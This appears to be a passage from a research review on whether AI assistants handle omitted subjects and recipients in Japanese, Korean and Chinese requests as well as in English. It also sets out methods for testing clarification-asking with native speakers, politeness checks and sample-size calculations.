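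There is less evidence on languages other than English. The results on trivia questions, the building games, later turns and rewards seem to come from English only. Wen and colleagues included some Chinese questions, and only Tao and colleagues worked mainly in Chinese. The ambiguities they studied, such as which game or ranking the user meant, would be just as unclear in English. None of these studies measured how often an assistant asks about a subject or object that the grammar allowed the user to leave out.

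## Whether users of some languages are served worse

An assistant could serve Japanese users worse than English users in two ways. It could handle the same omission worse in Japanese, for example by asking an English speaker who should get a message but picking someone for a Japanese speaker without asking. Or it could handle omissions the same way in both languages and still fail Japanese users more often because their requests leave out more. If it guesses wrong about one omitted detail in ten, a user who typically omits three details per request will see about three times as many wrong guesses as a user who omits one.

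Speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese omit more, so assistants will probably make some extra wrong guesses, although people mostly omit what a listener can work out. The claim that assistants handle the same omission unequally across languages is stronger, and testing it requires comparing requests that leave out the same information. For example, "Please pass on that I'll miss tomorrow's meeting" can be compared with the Osaka request because both leave out the recipient. The comparison also has to measure how much trouble each response causes the user, since an assistant that asks more clarifying questions isn't necessarily better.

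### Four possible causes

If assistants do handle the same gap worse in some languages, there are at least four possible reasons:

| Cause | What goes wrong with the Osaka request | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker command of the language | The model doesn't notice that *tsutaete* ("tell") has no recipient | It does better once someone marks the gap |
| Less preference data | The model can say what is missing if asked, but guesses anyway | It does better after training on more Japanese preference judgments |
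| Norms carried over from English | The model asks and apologises as much as an American user would want | Judgments by Japanese speakers change its behaviour, but the same number translated from English don't |
| Missing cultural knowledge | The model doesn't know that a message to a client should call Ms Tanaka just *Tanaka* | It gets the name right once someone explains the convention |

The causes overlap, because a language with little preference data usually has little training text of any kind. Norms carried over from English are easy to miss, because they would make an assistant behave the same way in every language. Even if it asks clarifying questions equally often in each language, that wouldn't prove that it serves everyone equally well.

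### Following instructions in other languages

Most multilingual tests use complete requests, so they can show whether a model is weaker in a language, but not how it handles a request that doesn't say who the recipient is.

*BenchMAX* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the same tasks in 17 languages. Native speakers corrected nearly all of the translations. One task has 429 prompts with rules a program can check, such as writing an advertisement in fewer than eight sentences without the word "mileage". Averaged over the 17 languages, Llama 3.3 70B scored 85%, DeepSeek-V3 84% and GPT-4o Mini 79%, while the weakest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 46%.

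Scores on some other tasks varied a lot by language. DeepSeek-V3 got more than 50% of science questions right in English and French but less than 40% in Telugu. English didn't always come out on top, since Qwen2.5 did better on the science questions in Korean. Huang and colleagues measured the disadvantage of other languages like this:

GAP = average over the other languages of max(English score − that language's score, 0)

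Larger models generally scored higher, but in most model families they had a smaller gap between English and other languages than the smaller models did on only slightly more than half of the tasks. The formula counts the gap as zero when a model scores higher in another language than in English, so random variation alone would produce a positive gap.

A bad translation can also make a model look weak. Llama 3.1 70B's average on the rule-checking task fell from 76% to 67% with uncorrected Google translations. It fell to 54% with GPT-4o Mini's translations, partly because GPT-4o Mini didn't always translate the instructions it was given. Any study that reports a ten-point gap on machine-translated prompts therefore has to show that the translation didn't cause it.

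Two newer studies also found that models do better in English. *IndicIFEval* (2026) tested rule-following on the same 321 prompts in English and 14 Indian languages. Models consistently scored higher in English than their average for the Indian languages, though the gap was generally smaller for larger models. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) tested models on 20 requests for advice in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. Another language model graded the answers and scored every model highest in English, but it may judge English more reliably than the other languages.

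### Agents in ten languages

The most relevant successor to BenchMAX is *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that act on a user's email and calendar. It ran seven agents on an English test machine-translated into ten languages, and counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. Every agent did worse outside English. The drop was 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18.4 for the weakest Qwen model.

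Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to the agents, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to grading errors. If that split held for Claude Opus 4.7, about 5 points of its 9-point gap would come from the model itself. The gap persisted when models had more time to reason.

Of the four kinds of task, the one involving ambiguity was the hardest in English and in the other languages. This ranking doesn't show whether the drop in performance from English was larger on ambiguous tasks than on the rest.

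Three linguists who read through the agents' actions found a problem like the ambiguity of *kaigi*, which can mean "meeting" or "meetings". Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't have articles like "the" or regular plural endings, and the loss of these clues led to the most consequential cases of agents doing more than the user wanted. For example, a natural Japanese version of "Delete the email from Kim" is キムさんからのメールを削除して (*Kimu-san kara no mēru o sakujo shite*), which could also mean "Delete the emails from Kim", so an agent that deletes all of them has followed a possible reading of the request.

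Caciolai and colleagues count such cases as agent failures. That is fair if the agent had reason to suspect the user meant one email and could have asked. But the Japanese request leaves out something the English one states, so these cases don't show that agents handle the same omission differently in the two languages. They are better evidence that an agent that rarely asks for clarification will do more damage in languages that leave more unmarked.

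Outside English, the agents also looked things up more and made fewer changes. This might be sensible caution, or they might have been lost.

### Testing command of the language by itself

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) argues that when two leading models differ on popular multilingual tests, the difference mostly reflects mathematical reasoning or recall of facts. A low score on a Korean test may therefore have little to do with how well the model handles Korean. The paper proposes having a model translate a text through other languages and back, then checking what has changed.

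This is a better test of general language skill, but it could miss the skill that matters most for zero pronouns. A model could translate a Japanese text into Korean and back, leave out the same subjects each time, and return the original without working out who they were. Going through English would be harder, although Nozue and colleagues' results suggest that a model can often avoid naming anyone in English too.

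For Chinese, Li and colleagues' experiment is closer to the evidence in the table, since DeepSeek R1's translations improved greatly once the researchers marked the gaps. But the experiment doesn't show that R1 would do better with an equally incomplete request in English.

### How preferences transfer between languages

Developers have far more preference data in English than in most other languages, so researchers are looking for ways to reuse it. The usual method takes pairs of responses to the same prompt and trains the model to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, extended this to four responses at a time. For a Korean prompt, the model learns this order:

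good Korean response > good English response > bad Korean response > bad English response

Each response gets a score *s*, which measures how much more likely the model has become to write it since training began. For every pair in the list, the model incurs a penalty of

weight × log(1 + e^−(s_better − s_worse))

The penalty shrinks as the better response's lead over the worse one grows, and the weight depends on the two responses' ranks. Including English responses lets the model use what it already knows about good answers in English, while ranking Korean responses highest discourages it from replying in English.

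Lee and colleagues took 3,000 examples from an English preference collection, had GPT-5 translate them into five languages, and trained three older models. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B's responses beat those of the same model before preference training, with an adjustment for length:

| Language | Pairs (usual method) | Ranking of four |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 65.0% | 68.5% |
| Chinese | 60.2% | 62.5% |
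| Indonesian | 59.2% | 68.0% |
| Swahili | 46.2% | 61.8% |
| Bengali | 34.8% | 53.9% |

A score below 50% means preference training made the responses worse. After training with the usual method, the model's Bengali responses lost about two in three comparisons with its responses from before it. Every language had the same number of examples, so the amount of preference data can't explain why Korean improved and Bengali got worse. The most likely reason is that Llama 3 is weaker in Bengali, though the translations or GPT-5's judgments of the responses may also have been worse in that language. The ranking method helped Bengali most here, but Bengali stayed below 50% with the other two models.

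Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, look instead for a starting point from which a model can learn any language's preferences quickly. Let *L*(ω) be the model's error on one language's preference judgments when its parameters are ω. Ordinary training on many languages would minimise the average of *L*(ω). Lin and colleagues minimise the average of

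L(ω − α∇L(ω))

The expression in brackets is the model after one small training step on that language, where α sets the step size. The method therefore favours a starting point that improves quickly in every language, even if it is not the best in any of them. With 100 preference judgments in a new language, the method raised win rates by up to 33.4% over standard methods.

That is the best result, not the average, and the models had only 270 million and 7 billion parameters. But if larger models show similar gains, a shortage of preference data would be fairly easy to fix, because a few native speakers can make a hundred judgments in an afternoon.

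### What translated preferences might teach

Reusing English preferences could also pass on English habits. Suppose an English collection contains the request "Tell Sato I'll be absent tomorrow", with a finished message as the preferred response and "Who will be absent?" as the rejected one. The judgment is right, because the user said "I". A natural Japanese translation drops that word:

明日欠席すると佐藤さんに伝えて
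*Ashita kesseki suru to Satō-san ni tsutaete*
"Tell Ms Sato that Ø will be absent tomorrow."

If the translator drops the "I", asking who the subject is makes some sense, but the data still marks that question as the worse response. A model trained on many such examples would learn not to ask about a missing subject. If the translator keeps the "I" by writing 私が (*watashi ga*), the rating is still correct, but the model trains on Japanese that few people would type and sees no examples with the subject left out. Ratings of tone could carry over in the same way, because a brisk reply that English speakers liked would keep its high rating in Japanese.

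Lee and colleagues didn't test for this. They measured overall response quality, knowledge and reading comprehension, but not directness or how often the model asked clarifying questions. Lin and colleagues' win rates don't isolate it either. A convincing test would be to train two copies of a model, one on translated judgments and the other on Japanese speakers' judgments of requests they might really send, and compare how often each copy asked clarifying questions.

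### American answers to questions in other languages

There is better evidence that models carry over assumptions about the user's country. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. The questions were in 12 languages, including Japanese, Korean and Chinese, and named no country.

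The American answer is sometimes also the local one, since Indonesia and the United States share a drinking age of 21. The researchers allowed for this by subtracting the share of American answers they would expect from such coincidences:

US bias = observed share of responses with the American answer − expected share

Across the 11 languages other than English, the expected share was 26% and the observed share was 50%, an average bias of 0.24. The bias ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

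Much of this bias was fairly harmless. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the local answer and added the American one. For instance, when someone asked in Korean for "my" country code, a model listed the codes for Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan. It covered several readings of the question, which probably wasn't necessary. In another 6.5% of responses, the model gave the American answer instead of the local one. For example, when asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, a model gave the date of the US Constitution.

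Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuned versions had a higher US bias, and the increase was closely correlated with the number of answers they listed. Tuning seems to have trained them to cover more possibilities and to add the US by default. This is the strongest evidence here that training an assistant can spread one country's norms to other languages, but it concerns facts and doesn't show that tuning changes how often a model asks users what they mean.

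The wording of the questions may exaggerate the problem. Translators had instructions to translate literally, even where this sounded less natural. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for "parliament" instead of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Real users would often choose the local word, from which the model could infer which country they mean.

### Knowledge that models don't use

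A model that gives an answer unsuited to the user's country may still have the information needed to give the right one. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested this with conversations that contained clues to the user's country, such as the name of a French online shop. The user then asked about a picture, for example what temperature a thermometer showed. A French user should get the answer in Celsius and an American in Fahrenheit.

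After one clue, the models could name the user's country about 80% of the time, and after two they were almost always right. They chose suitable units much less often, even though they were prompted to answer in line with the user's background. When the researchers told them to work out the background first and then answer, they chose units about as accurately as they guessed the country, or more accurately. The larger models improved most. So the models usually had the information they needed to choose suitable units but didn't use it in their answers.

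The conversations were in English, which tests the models' use of cultural knowledge separately from their command of another language. In a small follow-up with translated conversations, the language made the country easy to guess, but the models still had trouble using that information. Most of the models were small, and the only commercial one was the inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the best assistants may do better.

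The models' defaults were only partly American. With no clues, the models that named a country chose the US most often, yet they usually gave measurements in metric units, which Americans don't normally use. Gemini, however, gave all prices in dollars.

An assistant writing to a client may similarly know that *Tanaka-san* should become *Tanaka* and still write *Tanaka-san*. An easy fix to try is telling it to work out who will read the message before it starts writing. But Miao and colleagues treat a country as a culture, which works for temperature units but is riskier for politeness, because people from the same country can want different levels of it.

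Models do lack some of the knowledge they need to answer Korean questions. Choi and colleagues found that spelling out what users had omitted raised GPT-5's score by 9.6 points on the Korean questions in HAERAE-Vision and by 4.8 points in a small English pilot. A model that classified the errors remaining after the rewrites attributed 19% of the Korean errors and 2.7% of the English ones to missing cultural knowledge, and only about 1% of the Korean errors to poor command of Korean. The English questions may have omitted less to begin with, because they came from Stack Exchange, where users expect well-specified questions.

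### Comparing how often assistants ask

No published study appears to have made a controlled comparison of how often assistants ask for clarification by default when requests in different languages leave the same thing unsaid. Su and Cardie's rates of 5% or less, for example, are for English only. Two studies come closer to such a comparison.

In Gan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ClarQ-LLM*, a model had to collect information from a simulated customer who left things out. A customer might order a pizza without giving the type or size. The researchers wrote the tasks in Chinese, translated them into English and adapted them to Western expectations. These are the results on 260 tasks in each language. "Extra questions" is the number the model asked per task minus the number of answers in the customer's script:

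| Model | Success, Chinese | Success, English | Extra questions, Chinese | Extra questions, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.8% | 48.5% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, chat format | 18.1% | 13.5% | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 25.8% | 29.6% | −0.7 | −0.6 |

GPT-4o completed six more tasks in Chinese than in English, while GPT-4 did slightly better in English. The format mattered far more than the language, since GPT-4o's success rate fell by more than 30 percentage points in both languages with the chat format. A student working in Chinese succeeded 80% of the time, and another working in English succeeded 85% of the time.

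This is mild evidence that these models asked clarifying questions about as well in Chinese as in English. It doesn't show much about whether they would have chosen to ask, because Gan and colleagues designed the prompt to make them ask. The models are also old, and the missing details, such as the size of a pizza, don't depend on Chinese grammar.

*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026) tested default behaviour, but with only one ambiguous prompt. The user says that "they" thought it better for the user's group to stay away, and asks what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the prompt three times in each of six languages. In German it asked for more information every time before offering any advice. In English it also pointed out the ambiguity and offered to help once it knew more, while in French it went on to give general guidance. Baluta reports that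 it went straight to practical advice in Spanish, Italian and Romanian.

Baluta attributes the differences to cultural norms, such as a German preference for precision. Grammar could also explain them. A natural translation into Spanish, Italian or Romanian, the three pro-drop languages in the set, would leave out "they", and a model may be less likely to ask who "they" are when the word isn't there. But 18 answers to one prompt are too few to distinguish these explanations from chance. The paper also contradicts itself on Spanish, since according to its discussion the Spanish answers set out several interpretations and did ask for clarification.

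The indirect evidence shows only that models tend to complete tasks less well outside English. The gap is probably largest for small models and for languages such as Bengali and Swahili. For the best agents it averaged about nine points across ten languages, and part of it came from the translations. A user who leaves out the recipient is therefore somewhat more likely to get a bad result in Japanese than in English, but nobody has shown that the assistant is less likely to ask in Japanese.

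## Testing an assistant in a particular language

To find out whether an assistant asks for clarification less often in Japanese than in English, a developer needs several hundred requests in each language and native speakers to judge them. The same procedure works for a single language if the developer only wants to check that the assistant handles omissions well.

### Collecting the requests

Translating English requests is the quickest way to get Chinese or Japanese ones, but translators tend to include words that speakers of those languages would leave out. *Detecting Syntactic Features of Translated Chinese* (Hu, Li and Kübler, 2018) compared 485 texts written in Chinese with 485 translated into it, nearly all from English. Pronouns in subject position were one of the strongest signs of a translation, while pronouns in object position were a much weaker one. A translated test would therefore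 often state what it is supposed to leave unsaid.

Having a model write the requests is also risky. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that model-written text had features typical of translated text in every language tested, and more of them in languages other than English.

Translation may matter less for other kinds of test, such as exam questions, which can still work quite well even if translation adds a few pronouns. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (Lin, Liu and Li, 2026), translating multiple-choice questions into Chinese and back into English lowered three models' scores by only about 2 points. However, the paper also cites a survey in which translated tests matched local people's judgments less well than tests originally written in the local language (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.68).

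A better method is to show native speakers a situation and have them type what they would type to an assistant. For example, they could see a calendar with a meeting tomorrow and a picture of someone ill in bed. Written instructions are worse, because people copy words from them. English speakers can respond to the same situations in English, which gives matching requests without translation.

Testers can compare results across all the requests, as typed, to see which users get worse results overall. To see whether the assistant handles a particular omission equally well in both languages, they can compare only the requests that leave out the same thing in each.

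### Adding rewrites and contexts

Each request also needs a rewrite that states what the original leaves unsaid, like those in HAERAE-Vision. Choi and colleagues had to reconstruct what strangers on a website had meant, but people who write requests for a test can explain their meaning when they write them.

Short contexts show whether the assistant uses what it has been told. Results are easier to interpret with one gap at a time, so this version of the Osaka request names the recipient:

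| Version | Text | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 明日の会議、欠席すると佐藤さんに伝えて<br>*Ashita no kaigi, kesseki suru to Satō-san ni tsutaete*<br>"Tell Ms Sato that Ø will be absent from tomorrow's meeting" | What the assistant does about the gap |
| Explicit rewrite | 明日の会議、私が欠席すると佐藤さんに伝えて<br>*Ashita no kaigi, watashi ga kesseki suru to Satō-san ni tsutaete*<br>"Tell Ms Sato that I will be absent from tomorrow's meeting" | Whether it can do the task at all |
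| Context that settles the gap | 田中さんが熱を出しました<br>*Tanaka-san ga netsu o dashimashita*<br>"Ms Tanaka has come down with a fever", then the original | Whether it works out that Ms Tanaka is the absentee |
| Context that leaves it open | 田中さんと私のどちらかしか出られません<br>*Tanaka-san to watashi no dochira ka shika deraremasen*<br>"Only one of us, Ms Tanaka or I, can attend", then the original | Whether it notices that both readings remain |

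If the assistant also fails on the rewrite, the omission isn't the cause. An assistant that simply picks the last name mentioned will pass the third version but fail the fourth. The developer should run every version twice, once with an assistant that can only draft and once with one that can send, because sending calls for more caution.

### Asking native speakers what they would do

Several native speakers then read each version and say how they would respond in the assistant's place. They should answer before seeing a list of possible readings, because the list would show them that there is more than one. Afterward, they say which reading they would adopt and which politeness levels they would accept.

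Neither a linguist's nor a model's judgment of what is ambiguous can substitute for testing. The human builders studied by Madge and colleagues asked mostly about the task rather than about ambiguous wording, and the model Sasaki and Yamamoto tested called most of the complete Japanese questions ambiguous.

For a test of cultural errors, *JuICE* (2026) recruited 44 people who had spent at least half their lives in the country concerned and were proficient in both its language and English. The residence requirement is sensible here too, but requiring English is unnecessary and might favour people who are used to saying things explicitly.

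It is better to record the share of speakers who would ask a question than to take a majority vote. If 11 of 20 native speakers (55%) would ask and 9 would go ahead, a majority vote would label the question as needed and mark an assistant wrong for doing what nine of them would do. Where the scoring needs a yes or no, the developer could count a question as needed if at least 80% would ask and as needless if at most 20% would, and report the requests in between separately. Those cut-offs are arbitrary, so the developer should choose them before seeing any results.

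Some disagreement between speakers comes from carelessness. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates real differences in interpretation from inconsistency in how people report their own view. Giving each speaker a few of the same requests again a week later helps to tell the two apart, because someone who gives the same minority answer twice probably means it.

Researchers disagree about how many people should judge each item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating each on many documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings each on half as many. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than fewer. One rating is too few for a request that leaves something unsaid, because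 the split between speakers is part of the result. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests a compromise of assigning more people to the items they are likely to disagree on. A developer could start with five speakers per request and add fifteen more wherever the five disagree.

### Scoring the responses

Five things need separate scores:

- **Reading:** did the assistant adopt a reading that native speakers would adopt?
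- **Politeness level:** did it use one they would accept, both to the user and in the draft?
- **Type of response:** was it a silent guess, a stated assumption, several readings, open wording or a question?
- **Needless questions:** how often did it ask when speakers would have gone ahead?
- **Missed questions:** how often did it go ahead when speakers would have asked?

A single asking rate hides the last two. Imagine three assistants that each get 100 requests, 20 of which need a question:

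| Assistant | Questions asked | Missed questions | Needless questions | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 2 | 96 |
| B | 20 | 16 | 16 | 68 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

Assistants A and B both ask a question 20% of the time, but A's decisions about when to ask are nearly always right, while B's are no better than chance. Counting right decisions separates the two, but it also ranks C, which never asks, above B, because most requests need no question.

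*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses precision (here, the share of the assistant's questions that were needed) and recall (the share of needed questions that it asked). Both are 90% for A and 20% for B, and C's recall is zero.

*AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions about pictures, such as what "the man" is holding when there are several men. With a prompt, one model asked for clarification on about 44% of the ambiguous questions, and adjusting its internal activations as well raised this to 92%. But models adjusted this way also asked for clarification more often when the question was clear. When a classifier decided which questions were ambiguous, the share of all questions that the three models handled appropriately rose from 59% to 77%.

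Whether it is worse to ask a needless question or to miss a necessary one depends on the task. *CLARA* (2026) describes a system for querying cancer data that missed no critical question but interrupted 13 queries needlessly. A rival system was more accurate and interrupted less, but it missed one question that would have changed the result. A researcher may prefer the first system, while someone running hundreds of routine queries may prefer the second.

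The scorer should also check what each clarifying question would settle. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, a single clarifying question produced nothing usable about two-thirds of the time. Questions that asked only about a location failed even more often. A Japanese question that names neither the absent person nor the recipient would also raise the asking rate without settling anything.

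People find it much easier to label a response than to judge whether it was appropriate. Two annotators who labelled 100 responses for Riedler and colleagues agreed 97% of the time on whether each contained a relevant clarifying question. In *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a test of Korean in-car assistants, three annotators judged whether the assistant had sought clarification properly when a request was unclear, and they disagreed on 32 of 65 cases. This is a good reason to record the type of response first and compare it with the native speakers' choices afterwards.

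### Checking politeness with verb endings

Jeong and colleagues also found that models are unreliable judges of politeness. Their assistants had to use one of three Korean speech styles: casual *hae*, polite *haeyo* or the more formal *hapsyo*. Eight models then judged whether responses kept to the assigned style. These judges often confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*, which are both polite but use different verb endings.

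The researchers added a simple check before the model's judgment. A program looks at the end of each sentence and rejects the response if it finds an ending that doesn't belong to the assigned style. For instance, a sentence ending in 요 (*yo*) can't be *hapsyo*. Only responses that pass go to the model judge. This is how often the verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators, averaged over the eight judges:

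| Speech style | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| *Hae* | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| *Haeyo* | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| *Hapsyo* | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| All | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The gain is large for such a simple fix, though there were only 54 *hapsyo* responses and the human annotators disagreed with each other on 14 of them. The check's lists for *hae* and *hapsyo* both include 다 (*da*), so it can't distinguish the plain 간다 (*ganda*, "goes") from the formal 갑니다 (*gamnida*), and the model judge has to make that distinction.

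The endings are also specific to Korean. A Japanese version could look for *desu* and *-masu*, but only in the main verb of each sentence, because a polite message may contain plain forms in reported speech. It would also have to separate the draft from what the assistant says to the user. A check of endings shows only whether the assistant used a given level, so the native speakers must judge whether that level suited the recipient.

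### Following the conversation to the end

Scoring only an assistant's first response leaves out what happens after it asks a question. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) argues for testing the whole policy, including how the assistant uses the reply and when it stops asking. Zhao and colleagues count how often a model asks another question when it already has everything it needs.

The Japanese benchmark AmbigAct-40 follows the conversation until the assistant finds out what the user wants. In *R-Clarify*, Chen and Yoshino (2026) built it from 545 cases of vague things people might say at home, each paired with one of 40 actions. In two of these cases, the user says ちょっと休憩しようかな (*chotto kyūkei shiyō kana*, "maybe I'll take a little break"), but wants a banana in one and a cup in the other.

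In each attempt, the assistant may ask up to two questions and then chooses an action. If the action is wrong, it writes itself a note and tries again. Pass@*k* is the share of cases in which it succeeds within *k* attempts. Chen and Yoshino discount this for the length of the conversation:

DPass@*k* = Pass@*k* × average of α^(s − 1) over the successful cases

Here *s* is the number of steps in the successful attempt, counting each question and the final action, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9, a success without questions counts as 1, a success after one question as 0.9 and a success after two as 0.81.

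With three attempts, the best of three models scored 67.0% on Pass@3 and 62.2% on DPass@3 when it could ask questions and keep notes. Its Pass@3 was 51.9% with neither, 54.7% with questions alone and 55.2% with notes alone, so most of the improvement came from using them together.

The discount applies to questions but not to failed attempts. An assistant that brings two wrong things and then the right one, without asking, gets full credit, while one that asks a single question and is right the first time gets 0.9. This may be tolerable when the assistant is fetching bananas, but with a message that goes out at once, it would mean telling two wrong people about the absence. The developer should therefore also report success on the first attempt.

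GPT-5.2 simulated the user in these tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people and found the simulated users too cooperative, which made agents look more successful than they were with people. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users also said things like "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their turns, against 20% for real users. This is a particular problem for a politeness test because an assistant may take its tone from the user. Simulated users are useful for catching faults early, but the final test should include real people.

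### How many requests are enough

Suppose an assistant asks about 10% of English requests and 5% of Japanese ones. To detect a difference this size, a developer can use a standard approximation, which Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, includes in a software library for comparing models. The number of requests needed in each language is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two asking rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.05 and 0.10,

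n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 431

The test needs about 430 requests per language. Detecting a larger difference takes far fewer, and about 90 per language would be enough to tell 30% from 50%.

The 430 requests all have to be different. Running 43 requests ten times each also gives 430 responses, but much less information, because responses to the same request tend to be alike. Responses to the four versions of one request also tend to be alike, so the analysis should treat them as a group.

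The formula also assumes that the two sets of requests are independent. If speakers of both languages responded to the same situations, the developer can compare the requests in pairs, and only pairs in which the assistant asked in just one language count towards the difference. Suppose it asked in both languages in 4% of pairs, only in English in 6% and only in Japanese in 1%. The rates are still 10% and 5%, but about 220 pairs would be enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula for paired tests that also allows for several runs of each question.

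Measuring how often an assistant fails to ask a needed question takes a larger collection of requests, because only those that call for a question count. If one request in five calls for one, a developer would have to collect about 2,150 requests per language to get 430 that count. It would be less work to have a few speakers sort the requests first, then focus on those where at least one speaker would ask a question.
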